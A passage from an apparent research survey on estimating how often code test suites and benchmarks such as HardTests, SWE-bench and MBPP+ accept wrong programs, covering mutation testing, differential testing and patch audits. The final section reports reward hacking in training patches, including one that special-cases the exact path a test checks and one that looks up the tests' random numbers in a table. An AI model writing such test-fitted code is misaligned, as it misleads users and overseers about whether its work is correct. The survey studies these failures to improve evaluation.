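| 4 and above | 17.8% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 82.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% |

On the hardest problems, most of the 7B model's programs that pass the TACO tests are wrong, while most of those that pass HardTests are correct. On human-written programs, the two suites have similar precision, with TACO higher at the three easier levels.

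### Separating the mix from the kind of error

Comparing the columns for different authors mixes the share of correct programs with the kind of error. Judging two suites on the same programs avoids this. If a suite has true-positive rate *t* and precision *p*, it accepts *t*(1 − *p*)/*p* wrong programs for every correct program in the pool. The number of correct programs is the same for both suites and cancels out, which leaves the ratio of their false-positive rates:

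$$\frac{f_A}{f_B} = \frac{t_A(1-p_A)/p_A}{t_B(1-p_B)/p_B}$$

Applying this to the published precision and recall at the hardest level gives these approximate ratios:

| Author of the programs | Wrong programs TACO accepts for each one HardTests accepts | Wrong programs CodeContests accepts for each one HardTests accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 2.6 | 4.9 |
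| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Human contestants | 0.9 | 1.2 |

HardTests is far better than the older suites at rejecting the small model's wrong programs, but only about as good as TACO at rejecting wrong programs written by humans. The mix of right and wrong programs no longer affects the comparison, so either the errors or the problems must differ between the model's programs and the human ones.

The first ratio in the table was probably calculated from few programs. For the 7B model, the true-positive rates at this level were 90% for TACO, 95% for HardTests and 100% for CodeContests, which is consistent with a sample of about 20 correct programs. With 20 correct programs, TACO would have accepted 18 of them and about 83 wrong ones, and HardTests would have accepted 19 of them and 15 wrong ones.

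He and colleagues attribute HardTests' advantage on model code to slow programs, which make up 30.0% of the models' failures but 14.9% of the human ones. Suppose this were the only difference between the two groups. For the same number of wrong programs, doubling the slow ones could at most double the number TACO accepts and reduce the number HardTests accepts by 18%. The ratio of TACO's number to HardTests' could then rise by a factor of about 2.4, from 0.9 to 2.2. That is enough to explain GPT-4o's ratio but not the 7B model's, unless the 7B model's failures on hard problems include many more slow programs than the 30% average for all three models.

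The share of failures caused by slow programs isn't fixed, either. In the study of 80 problems, slow programs made up only 5 of DeepSeek-R1's 75 failures, or about 7%. Different problems may explain some of the difference, but a share measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Other comparisons of human and model errors

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured five test suites on 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, to 7,538 problems. The paper's own method, also called AutoCode, uses a language model to write both the tests and the programs that check the inputs and outputs.

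| Suite | False-positive rate | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

TACO again accepts slightly fewer wrong human programs than HardTests, so this second study supports the surprising last row of the ratios above. But HardTests accepted about 93% of the correct human programs in He and colleagues' study and only 74% in this one, so the choice of problems or the way each team ran the tests must have made a considerable difference.

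Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoCode on 720 recent Codeforces problems with 33 model-written programs each, and its false-positive rate was 1.3%. This is lower than the 3.7% for human programs, but it doesn't show that model errors are easier to catch, because the problems were different and a newer model had written the tests. The human and model programs in the study by He and colleagues also came from different problems. A clean comparison would run the same test suite and judge on wrong human and model programs for the same problems.

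Ma and colleagues report that test suites built mainly from model-generated data miss a much larger share of the bugs in human-written programs than of those in model-written ones. When they plotted the programs by their patterns of errors, the model errors formed tight clusters and the human errors were widely spread. This suggests that models tend to make similar mistakes, and that a pool of wrong programs taken from one model covers a narrow range of mistakes.

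Model-written tests can miss the same mistakes that models make in their programs. On older AtCoder problems, Ma and colleagues found that models' solutions did substantially better on tests the models had written than on the official tests. A model that misreads a problem may write a wrong program and then fail to test for that misreading. The pool should therefore include programs from models that did not help write the suite.

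Wrong programs written by people can't simply replace those written by models, because weak tests also accept many wrong model programs. Ma and colleagues took model solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode, an interview practice site. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. These percentages are again shares of accepted programs.

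### Repeated errors in the pool

Samples from one model often repeat the same mistake, and so do human submissions. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* how strongly this affects the measured false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. On 100 problems, tests written by a Claude 4 model accepted almost none of the wrong human programs in an unfiltered pool. Tests made the same way accepted nearly half of those in a pool chosen for variety.

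To choose the varied pool, Luo and colleagues recorded which official tests each program failed, as a row of zeros and ones. They discarded programs that failed more than 80% of the tests. From the rest, they selected a set in which no row was a combination of the others and the failures overlapped as little as possible. The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems.

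For one problem, which asks for the largest and smallest number in a window sliding along a list, this reduced 96 wrong programs to 8. One of the eight reads the answer before adding the newest number to the window, and fails eight of the ten tests. Another reserves 510,000 places in memory where the problem needs about a million, and fails only two tests. A third also reserves too little memory, but for a different list. Programs with different patterns of failures can therefore contain the same kind of mistake.

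To estimate how often a suite accepts a particular model's wrong programs, researchers should keep repeats in the pool, because the model will continue to make common mistakes often. A varied pool is more useful for comparing two suites, since both will catch the common mistakes. Picking programs at random doesn't provide that variety. Luo and colleagues found that 20 random programs per problem gave much the same scores as the full pool.

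Another option is to sort the pool by difficulty and report each group separately. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) does this for 118,611 incorrect human-written programs, using the position of the first official test each one fails. The 40% that fail earliest count as easy to catch, the next 30% as medium and the last 30% as hard. This method requires results from the official tests and assumes that the harder tests come later.

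### Artificial faults

Mutation testing needs neither contestants' programs nor samples from a model. A tool creates a "mutant" by making a small change to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A mutant is "killed" if the tests reject it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. If all the mutants are wrong, the false-positive rate on them is 1 minus this score.

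Some mutants are not wrong, however, because a change can leave the program's behaviour exactly the same. No general method can identify all of these equivalent mutants. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) used a stronger test suite to confirm that mutants were wrong. They mutated the reference solutions to HumanEval and to MBPP, another set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. They counted a mutant as a verified fault if it passed the original tests but failed the much larger set that *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* had added.

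Some mutants came from mutmut, a rule-based tool. Others came from five language models, which received the task and the correct program and were asked to introduce a subtle bug. The published counts give the following false-positive rates for the original tests, excluding mutants that would not run and those that passed both suites.

| Source of the mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 7.9% (126 of 1,599) | 11.4% (195 of 1,714) |
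| Five models, reasoning in a fixed template | 6.9% (49 of 707) | 10.6% (174 of 1,649) |
| Five models, reasoning freely | 14.4% (110 of 765) | 25.2% (422 of 1,676) |

Changing the prompt more than doubled the rate, even though the models did not see the tests in either case. When the free-form prompt included the tests, the models could target errors the tests would miss, and the rates rose to 86% and 92%. Those rates reflect a deliberate search rather than ordinary mistakes.

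The mutants that passed both suites add more uncertainty. The rule-based tool produced 179 of them on HumanEval. The rate would be 7.9% if all were equivalent to the original and 17.2% if all were wrong. One researcher examined 65 such mutants from the strongest model, which had seen the tests, and judged 49 to be real bugs, 9 equivalent and 7 ambiguous. The rule-based tool makes blind changes, so its share of equivalent mutants is probably higher.

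Whether mutants can stand in for real errors is a separate question. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes several ways to check. One is to see whether the tests that reveal a real bug also kill the mutants. Another is the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that a mutant fails with those that a real bug fails:

$$\text{Ochiai} = \frac{\text{tests that both fail}}{\sqrt{\text{tests the mutant fails} \times \text{tests the bug fails}}}$$

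If the mutant fails nine tests and the bug fails four, with three in common, the coefficient is 3/√(9 × 4), or 0.5. Mutants written by language models seem to do better on such checks than rule-based ones. Kiele and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model-written mutants had a 1.8 times higher rate of real-fault detection.

Even a high score wouldn't make the false-positive rates equal, because mutants can fail the same tests as real bugs and still be much easier or harder to catch on average. On HumanEval, the false-positive rate for models' real mistakes is 3.4%, well below all three rates in the table. One likely reason is that a mutant starts from a correct program and still gets most inputs right, while a model's failed attempt may have the whole idea wrong. The labels also came from readers in one study and tests in the other, so the difference is only suggestive. Mutants are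 an easy way to find gaps in test suites and compare suites, but the evidence doesn't support using them to estimate how often a suite accepts real model errors.

### Choosing the models, temperature and number of samples

It is best to sample wrong programs from the models that the suite will be used to evaluate. If these are unknown, sampling from several models of different strengths and reporting a separate rate for each is safer than using one model. Averaging the results for the 7B model and GPT-4o would hide the difference between 5.5 and 2.1 in the earlier table.

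Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses. A low temperature produces nearly the same program each time, and a high one produces more variety but also more careless mistakes. He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. Li and colleagues found that the best temperature rises with the number of samples, though solve rates changed little over a wide range of temperatures. To estimate the rate for a model in actual use, it makes sense to copy the temperature and prompt of that use. Researchers can also change the prompt to build a varied pool. Li and colleagues asked for half the programs in Python and half in C++, and added random topic labels and difficulty ratings to the prompts.

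More samples per task help less than one might expect, because a model tends to repeat itself. Ma and colleagues use a standard survey formula to show the same effect for similar tests, and it applies equally to programs. If *n* programs for a task have an average correlation ρ in whether the suite accepts them, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

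With a correlation of 0.3, ten programs give as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred give only as much as 3.3. Adding tasks or models is usually a better use of the budget than drawing more samples. Strong models are an exception, since they may need many samples to produce any wrong programs. A model that fails 2% of the time yields only 200 wrong programs from ten attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and most of these will probably come from the hardest tasks.

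A pool of sampled programs also becomes less representative as models improve. The strongest model used in HardTests, GPT-4o, came out in 2024, and AlphaCode's hand-checked programs came from a much weaker model. Newer models no longer make many of the mistakes in these pools, and the mistakes they still make may be harder to catch. A suite could therefore have a low false-positive rate on an old pool but accept a larger share of the incorrect programs that current models write. An old pool is still useful for comparing versions of a suite, but measuring the current rate requires new samples, recorded with the model, date, prompt and temperature.

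## Re-running accepted programs on stronger tests

Researchers can write more tests for a suite's tasks, run programs the suite has already accepted on them, and count how many now fail. There are plenty of accepted programs to use, such as the answers behind a benchmark's published scores. This method helps because rejected submissions and sampled mistakes are only useful if another judge has already found them wrong, and often there is no such judge.

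### What the new failures measure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the original suite on a set of programs and keep the ones it accepts.
2. Write a stronger suite, either by adding many tests or by looking for inputs that break particular programs.
3. Run the accepted programs on the stronger suite.
4. Divide the number that fail by the number run.

Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 tasks. The original suite accepts 80 of them, and 70 of those also pass the stronger suite, so the pass rate falls from 80% to 70%. If the stronger suite is always right, 10 of the 80 accepted programs are wrong, which gives a false discovery rate of 12.5%.

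The false-positive rate is much higher here. It is a share of all the wrong programs, which are the 10 new failures plus the 20 programs that the original suite rejected. If those 20 rejections were correct, the original suite accepted 10 of 30 wrong programs, or 33%. For a pass rate that falls from *a* to *b*,

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{a-b}{a} \qquad\qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

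No stronger suite is always right. It accepts some wrong programs, especially those whose bugs the original suite also misses, and this makes the estimate too low. It also rejects some correct programs because a test is illegal or too strict, and this makes the estimate too high. If *r* is the share of accepted programs that fail the stronger suite, *v* the share of those failures that are real, and *s* the share of wrong programs among those that pass both suites, then

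$$\text{false discovery rate} = r\,v + (1-r)\,s$$

With *r* = 12.5%, *v* = 80% and *s* = 3%, the result is 12.6%. The two errors almost cancel here, but they may not in other cases. Researchers can estimate *v* by reading the failures. Estimating *s* is harder, because they must look for rare bugs in many programs that have passed every test.

### When neither suite contains the other

The formulas based on *a* and *b* also assume that every program accepted by the stronger suite would pass the original one. This is true if the stronger suite includes all the original tests, but some researchers run only the new ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a study of MBPP, runs only the extra tests from MBPP+, a larger suite for the same tasks. On 313 of the 378 tasks, the extra tests and the original tests don't overlap. Of 70,431 programs that earned a reward by passing the extra tests during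 training, 987 (1.4%) failed the original ones.

When some programs fail the original tests but pass the new ones, the drop in pass rate understates how many accepted programs fail the new tests. Suppose the original tests accept 80 of 100 programs. If 10 of those 80 fail the new tests and 4 of the 20 rejected programs pass them, the pass rate falls by only 6 points, from 80% to 74%. Researchers should therefore run both sets of tests on the same programs and count the ones that pass the first and fail the second. Requiring a program to pass both sets, as the official MBPP+ score does, also solves the problem.

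### Adding hundreds of tests to short functions

Liu and colleagues introduced this approach for model-written code in 2023 with EvalPlus. The tool prompts ChatGPT with HumanEval's reference solutions to generate inputs meant to be difficult, then alters these inputs according to their data type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. This raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. The expected outputs came from the reference solutions, so the method is a form of differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

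The researchers also wrote code to check each task's input rules, such as "n must be greater than zero", and discarded inputs that broke them. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on *k*. When *k* is above 1, these figures don't measure the share of wrong programs, because pass@k counts solved tasks.

Most of the new tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues cut the suite to 16.1 tests per task and found it worked nearly as well. They kept tests that together ran the same branches of the code, killed the same mutants and caught the same wrong programs from other models. More seriously, some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, so a correct program fails any test whose expected output comes from such a bug.

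### Attacking one program at a time

Altering inputs at random exposes a bug only if one of the altered inputs triggers it. In *CodeHacker*, an AI agent instead reads each program and tries to find an input that makes it fail. The targets were about 6,000 contest submissions that had passed the tests in CodeContests+ but failed the official ones, so the researchers knew in advance that the submissions were wrong.

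The agent first tests its own validator and checker. It tries illegal inputs and wrong answers that they might accept, and legal inputs and correct answers that they might reject. It repairs any fault it finds, and human experts stepped in for fewer than 5% of cases. The agent then studies the target program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and writes code that generates an input meant to make it fail. An attack succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, a standard solution handles it correctly and the target fails.

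The most successful model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 64.8% of its targets, or 23.8% with step-by-step reasoning turned off. It therefore failed on more than a third of programs known to be wrong, which is direct evidence that counting new failures can miss many bugs.

On 2,000 problems, adding the successful attacks lowered the false-positive rate from 14.3% to 3.7% where each input has one right answer, and from 16.0% to 4.0% where a checker is needed. On its own, removing illegal inputs had slightly raised this rate. The true-positive rate fell by less than 0.3 percentage points in both groups, compared with 10 points in the Meta study. Experts examined 600 randomly chosen attacks and found that all were legal and broke their targets. This is strong evidence that the tests are sound, but the agent wrote them to break wrong submissions from this same collection, so the tests would probably accept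 more than 4% of other wrong programs.

The new tests also lowered the scores of five models. The last two columns apply the formulas above to the published pass rates.

| Model | Original pass rate | Pass rate with new tests | Share of accepted programs that are wrong | Share of wrong programs originally accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% | 8.9% |
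| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% | 6.7% |

The weakest model has the highest false discovery rate, but the strongest has the highest false-positive rate. Strong models' mistakes may be harder to catch, but the evidence is weak because the differences come from drops of only two or three points.

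### Two attempts on the same repository tasks

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real issues in 12 Python projects. An AI agent receives the issue description and the project's code, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests come from the developers' own fix, known as the reference patch. The developers wrote them to check that fix, not to catch every mistake someone else might make.

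For a subset called SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers screened tasks and kept 500. They looked mainly for unclear issues and tests that might reject correct patches, so the screening did less to find tests that accept incorrect patches.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to decide where in each project new tests belonged and to write them. If an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers read the patch and the test to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to ignore missing data. The original test had missing values in both lists of coordinates. One agent's patch removed missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch failed a new test that had a missing value in only one list.

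Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with inadequate tests across two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. On these tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of 599 accepted patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.8%). These percentages can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because they cover only tasks already found to have weak tests. Yu and colleagues also report a total of 345 wrong patches, but some of these had failed the original tests. They were marked as passing because the software that reads the test logs misread some test names, for example when a log entry ran over two lines.

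Some of the same researchers then built a more aggressive tool, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It first had GPT-5 write tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It then loosened tests that were too closely tied to the reference patch and added tests for related lines of code that the tests had not yet run. Next, GPT-5 wrote up to two patches per task that were meant to be wrong but still passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each patch was equivalent to the reference, and GPT-5 added tests to catch those that were not. If a patch judged equivalent failed a test, GPT-5 loosened that test.

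The researchers ran both sets of new tests on the 11,041 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from the top 30 agents:

| New tests | Accepted patches rejected | Share | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 | 1.0% | 10 |
| SWE-ABS | 2,184 | 19.8% | 251 |

The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% on the SWE-ABS tests. If all the original and new rejections were correct, the original tests accepted about 36% of these agents' wrong patches.

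The UTBoost figure is too low, because SWE-ABS found real bugs that UTBoost had missed. In one task, an admin page should have shown a "Save as new" button to anyone with permission to add records. An agent's patch also required permission to change existing records, so the button was hidden from users who could add records but not change them.

The SWE-ABS figure may be too high. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 were too strict. One of these tasks was to fix a crash that occurred when the program displayed certain data. The reference patch also happened to shorten the text to 42 characters, and the new test required this, so it would reject a correct fix that printed more. The researchers corrected these tests before producing the figures above. Leaving out the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%, so nearly a quarter of the 2,184 rejections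 came from tasks whose tests had needed correction.

They report the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks with an over-strict test, not the share of correct patches rejected. Two of the researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 logic errors and 35 incomplete fixes. Because they assumed the patches were wrong, their results can't show how many were correct.

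Some cases are also debatable. One issue asked developers to change how a database tool passes a password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text, and 25 accepted patches failed a new test that uses a number as the password. The study's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so someone who judges patches by the issue alone could reasonably accept all 25.

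The drop in score also depends on which model writes the tests. On the same 50 tasks, tests by GPT-5 lowered the average score by 19.4 points, and those by the open model GLM-4.7 lowered it by 15.9. The safest conclusion is that the original tests accept many wrong patches, but the exact share is uncertain.

### Judging 2,821 disagreements

In an experiment on the effects of training with weak tests, a small Qwen model wrote 2,821 programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extra MBPP+ tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined all of them and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were actually wrong.

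The study first tried to check the labels with small samples. In a sample of 24, eight verdicts depended on faults in the tests. In a second sample of 20 programs labelled wrong, the evidence overturned six of the labels. The study then switched to written rules that covered all the programs.

Each rule applied to a particular task. It described which failures to excuse and gave the evidence, and a human had to sign it before the analysis software would calculate a total. The rules excused four kinds of failure:

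- **Wrong expected outputs.** One task asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution has a bug that makes it return 0 for "Aaa" instead of 1, and 48 of the 102 extra tests demand wrong answers like this.
- **Illegal inputs.** Another task requires whole numbers, but three tests use numbers stored as decimals, which crash correct programs. The rules excused all 97 of its programs.
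- **Unstated requirements.** A third task asks for the removal of names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference solution also requires the rest of the name to be lowercase, so programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of 111 tests.
- **Time limits.** Some programs gave correct answers but ran too slowly on large inputs.

Each excuse applied only to the failure it described, so programs that also failed valid tests still counted as wrong. This was true of five programs in the capital-letters task. In a task about balanced brackets, the instructions don't cover an empty string, so the 60 programs that failed only that test were excused, but 21 that failed other tests still counted as wrong.

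Over several versions of the rules, the share of programs judged wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then 47.57%. A new rule could only excuse more programs, which made it harder for the study to exaggerate the number of real bugs. But programs counted as wrong until a rule excused them, so the result depends on how thoroughly someone looked for reasons to excuse them. One person made all the rulings, so there is no measure of how often a second judge would disagree.

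The 47.57% figure gives every program equal weight. Averaging the share over tasks instead gives 81%, because a few tasks with faulty tests contributed many excused programs. Programs from the same task tend to be excused together, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 2,821 independent programs. The study's 95% interval, which accounts for this, runs from 36.4% to 60.5%.

The same procedure gave 45.37% for programs from a DeepSeek model and 62.78% for programs from a Llama model. The Llama programs received the least thorough audit, so further checking might excuse more of them. In all three groups, a large share of the new failures were real and a large share were not. The percentages describe only these tests and models, so they can't be used to correct the results of SWE-ABS or any other suite.

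### Checks before counting a failure

A failure on a stronger suite is good evidence that a program is wrong only after several checks. Those from the AtCoder audit apply here too: confirm the expected output with independent solutions, make sure the input is legal and repeat the failure. Suites built around a reference solution need four more:

1. **Run different correct programs.** Passing the reference solution isn't enough, because a test may demand one of its arbitrary choices. If several correct solutions fail a test, it is probably too strict. But widespread failure among unverified programs proves little, since they may all share the same mistake.
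2. **Rule out technical causes.** Use a longer time limit to separate slow programs from wrong ones, and make sure the software has read the test log correctly.
3. **Read failures from many tasks.** A random sample of programs may come mostly from a few tasks with faulty tests. The reader should be able to answer "correct", "wrong" or "unclear", and the report should give all three counts.
4. **Read some programs that pass both suites.** Bugs found here show that the count of new failures is too low. Finding none in a small sample doesn't rule them out.

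## Comparing accepted patches with the reference patch

A contest problem comes with thousands of attempts and a verdict on each. A task taken from a real software repository, such as those in SWE-bench, usually has only an issue, some tests and the developers' own fix, so there is no pool of rejected attempts to run the tests on. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for generated tests, builds pools of correct and incorrect patches for such tasks, but its labels come from each task's official tests, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*. A wrong patch that those tests accept ends up in the correct pool, so the pools can't be used to measure how often the official tests accept wrong patches.

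Researchers can also find errors in accepted patches by comparing them with the developers' reference patch. If an accepted patch is wrong and the reference is right, the two must behave differently on some input. Researchers can look for that input and then decide whether the difference is a bug. The methods below look for faults in a particular patch, whereas SWE-ABS, by Yu and colleagues, writes one stronger test suite per task and runs every patch on it.

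### Differential testing step by step

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) introduces PatchDiff, a tool for comparing accepted patches with the reference patch. In one example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while an agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points work with either patch, so the official tests accept both.

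PatchDiff compares two such patches as follows:

1. It skips the comparison if the patches are identical apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both versions and records which functions call which. From these records it picks up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
3. It gives a language model both patches, the chosen function and the surrounding code. The model writes ten test files per function, each meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. In the SymPy task, one test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. The reference raises the proper error and the agent's patch does not.
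4. If a test file shows no difference and some of its tests fail with both patches, the model gets two chances to repair them so that they pass with the reference.
5. It discards tests that call other parts of the project first, then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if the test passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.
6. A person reads the patches, the issue and the test results, and decides whether the difference is an error.

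Tests that target the changed code seem to find more differences. PatchDiff, which generates such tests, found differences in 56 of 133 patches, while two general-purpose test generators found none. However, those generators mostly failed to produce any tests, so the comparison is weak evidence about how good their tests would have been.

The rule for unstable tests can fail to exclude them. A test that fails at random 5% of the time with either patch has a 46% chance of passing 20 times with one and failing at least once with the other. Requiring 20 failures with the other patch would exclude nearly all such tests, but it would also miss real bugs that appear only occasionally. This weakness probably made little difference here, because the researchers attributed none of the differences they examined to chance.

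No version of this method can find a bug that the accepted patch shares with the reference, because the two then behave the same way.

### PatchDiff on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers edited as part of their fix. Wang and colleagues collected the 877 patches that the benchmark had accepted from three agents and first ran each project's other test files on them, which required no new tests. They ignored tests of coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results with the reference patch. They found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference passed. One of these patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result.

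PatchDiff then found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the reference patch. Of these, 45 had also failed the wider tests and 215 had passed them.

The researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Eleven of the incorrect patches fixed the issue but broke something else, six fixed only part of the problem, three made unrelated changes and two contained plain coding errors. One researcher made the judgments and consulted a colleague about doubtful cases.

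If the 77 are representative of the 260, the share of all 877 patches that are wrong lies between

$$\frac{22}{77}\times\frac{260}{877} = 8.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{22+51}{77}\times\frac{260}{877} = 28.1\%$$

The lower figure treats every uncertain patch as correct, and the higher one treats them all as wrong. Wu and colleagues caution that any such extrapolation depends on how the sample was drawn. Wang and colleagues call it a 30% sample but don't say it was drawn at random. The wider tests had caught 45 of the 260 patches, so a representative sample of 77 should contain about 13 of them. The actual sample contained 11, which is reassuringly close.

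Both bounds leave out the 23 patches that failed the wider tests but showed no difference in PatchDiff. One can also use the wider tests' results for all 68 patches and rely on the sample only for the remaining 215. The sample contains 66 such patches, of which 11 were incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

| Calculation | All uncertain patches correct | All uncertain patches wrong |
|---|---|---|
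| Sample applied to the 260 | 8.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, plus the 23 other failures | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| All 68 failures, plus the sample applied to the other 215 | 11.8% | 30.8% |

The researchers' headline estimate of 11.0% matches the left-hand figure in the middle row apart from rounding, so it counts every uncertain patch as correct and is better read as a lower bound than as a best guess. They put the resulting inflation of the agents' scores at 6.2 percentage points in the abstract and 6.4 in the text. Even without extrapolation, the study identified 79 wrong patches (9.0%), of which 68 failed the wider tests and the readers found another 11.

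These are all false discovery rates. The three agents attempted 500 tasks each, so 623 of the 1,500 attempts did not pass. If all 623 were wrong, the bottom row of the table corresponds to a false-positive rate between 14% and 30%. The real range is probably somewhat higher, because the official tests also reject some correct patches, and excluding them makes the denominator smaller.

### Why a difference is not yet an error

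Most of the 51 uncertain cases are uncertain because the issue leaves some details unspecified. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure to a file in Python's own format, because the figure's canvas is an object that can't be saved. An agent's patch left the canvas out and set it to "none" when the figure was loaded again, which is common practice. With the developers' patch, the canvas remains accessible after loading. The issue doesn't specify whether it should, so the researchers could not tell whether the agent's patch was wrong.

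Vague issues like this are common. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to look for tasks whose official tests require behavior the issue does not specify. Both models flagged the same 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In one task, a date selector crashed when given a very large year. The official test requires it to return the text "0-0-0", but returning the submitted values would also stop the crash. On tasks with known answers, the pair of models caught 89% of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, so the 23% and 35% figures are believable.

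Aggarwal and Hu study the opposite error, in which tests reject correct patches. A test generated from the reference patch can also reject a correct patch. If PatchDiff had compared the two fixes for the date selector, it would have reported a difference, and a careless reader might have recorded it as a bug.

The reference patch can also be flawed. Two of the four patches that Wang and colleagues judged correct differed from the reference only because the developers had also made changes unrelated to the issue. The other two differed only on illegal inputs, for which no behaviour is right or wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study of Java repairs in which generated tests flagged 16 of the 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and six were false alarms, caused partly by illegal inputs and imperfect reference patches.

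Experienced developers don't always approve of reference patches either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed patches without knowing who had written them. They would have accepted only 68% of 47 reference patches, all of which the projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that about half of the AI patches that pass the tests would not be accepted. Maintainers can reject a patch for poor style as well as for bugs, so the estimate does not measure how many patches are wrong. But the results do show that a patch that differs from the reference isn't necessarily worse.

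Some doubt remains even when people judge the patches. In another study covered by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five opinions on each, and all five agreed on only 118. A study that labels every difference "correct" or "incorrect" will therefore make its results look more certain than they are.

### Patches that trained a model

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) applies the same comparison to patches already used as training data. The patches come from SWE-smith, a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working projects. SWE-smith's creators released 5,016 trajectories, or records of an agent's work, that they had used to train a coding model. They kept a trajectory only if its patch passed the task's tests, so any wrong patch among them got past the tests and was used to train the model.

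Rajan recovered 3,973 patches and set aside the 280 whose code matched the reference. From the rest, the audit took one patch per task in 12 projects. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the issue and both patches and wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marked each input according to whether the issue described that case. The program ran twice on the reference, which removed inputs with unstable results, and once on the accepted patch. This gave a result for 873 patches:

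- 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case described in the issue.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong, according to a model that reviewed the 169. It judged another 91 differences harmless, such as a change in the order of results, and 18 unclear.

Some of the 60 patches are blatantly fitted to the tests. One contains a special case for the exact path the test checks. Another checks for the random numbers the tests generate and looks up the answers in a table. Others contain more ordinary mistakes, such as a function that loads 400 components when it should load 589.

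The 6.9% figure depends on the reviewer. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and added 32 more. The share is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. A third review of 40 randomly chosen cases agreed with the first on 90% of them. All three reviewers were Claude models, a Claude model also wrote the test inputs, and no person labelled any case. Models from one family may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent human experts.

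Rajan also had a model write tests that pass with the reference patch and fail with the wrong one, and succeeded for 55 of the 60 wrong patches. Such a test proves that the two patches behave differently and makes the difference easy to reproduce, but judging whether the difference is an error still depends on the review.

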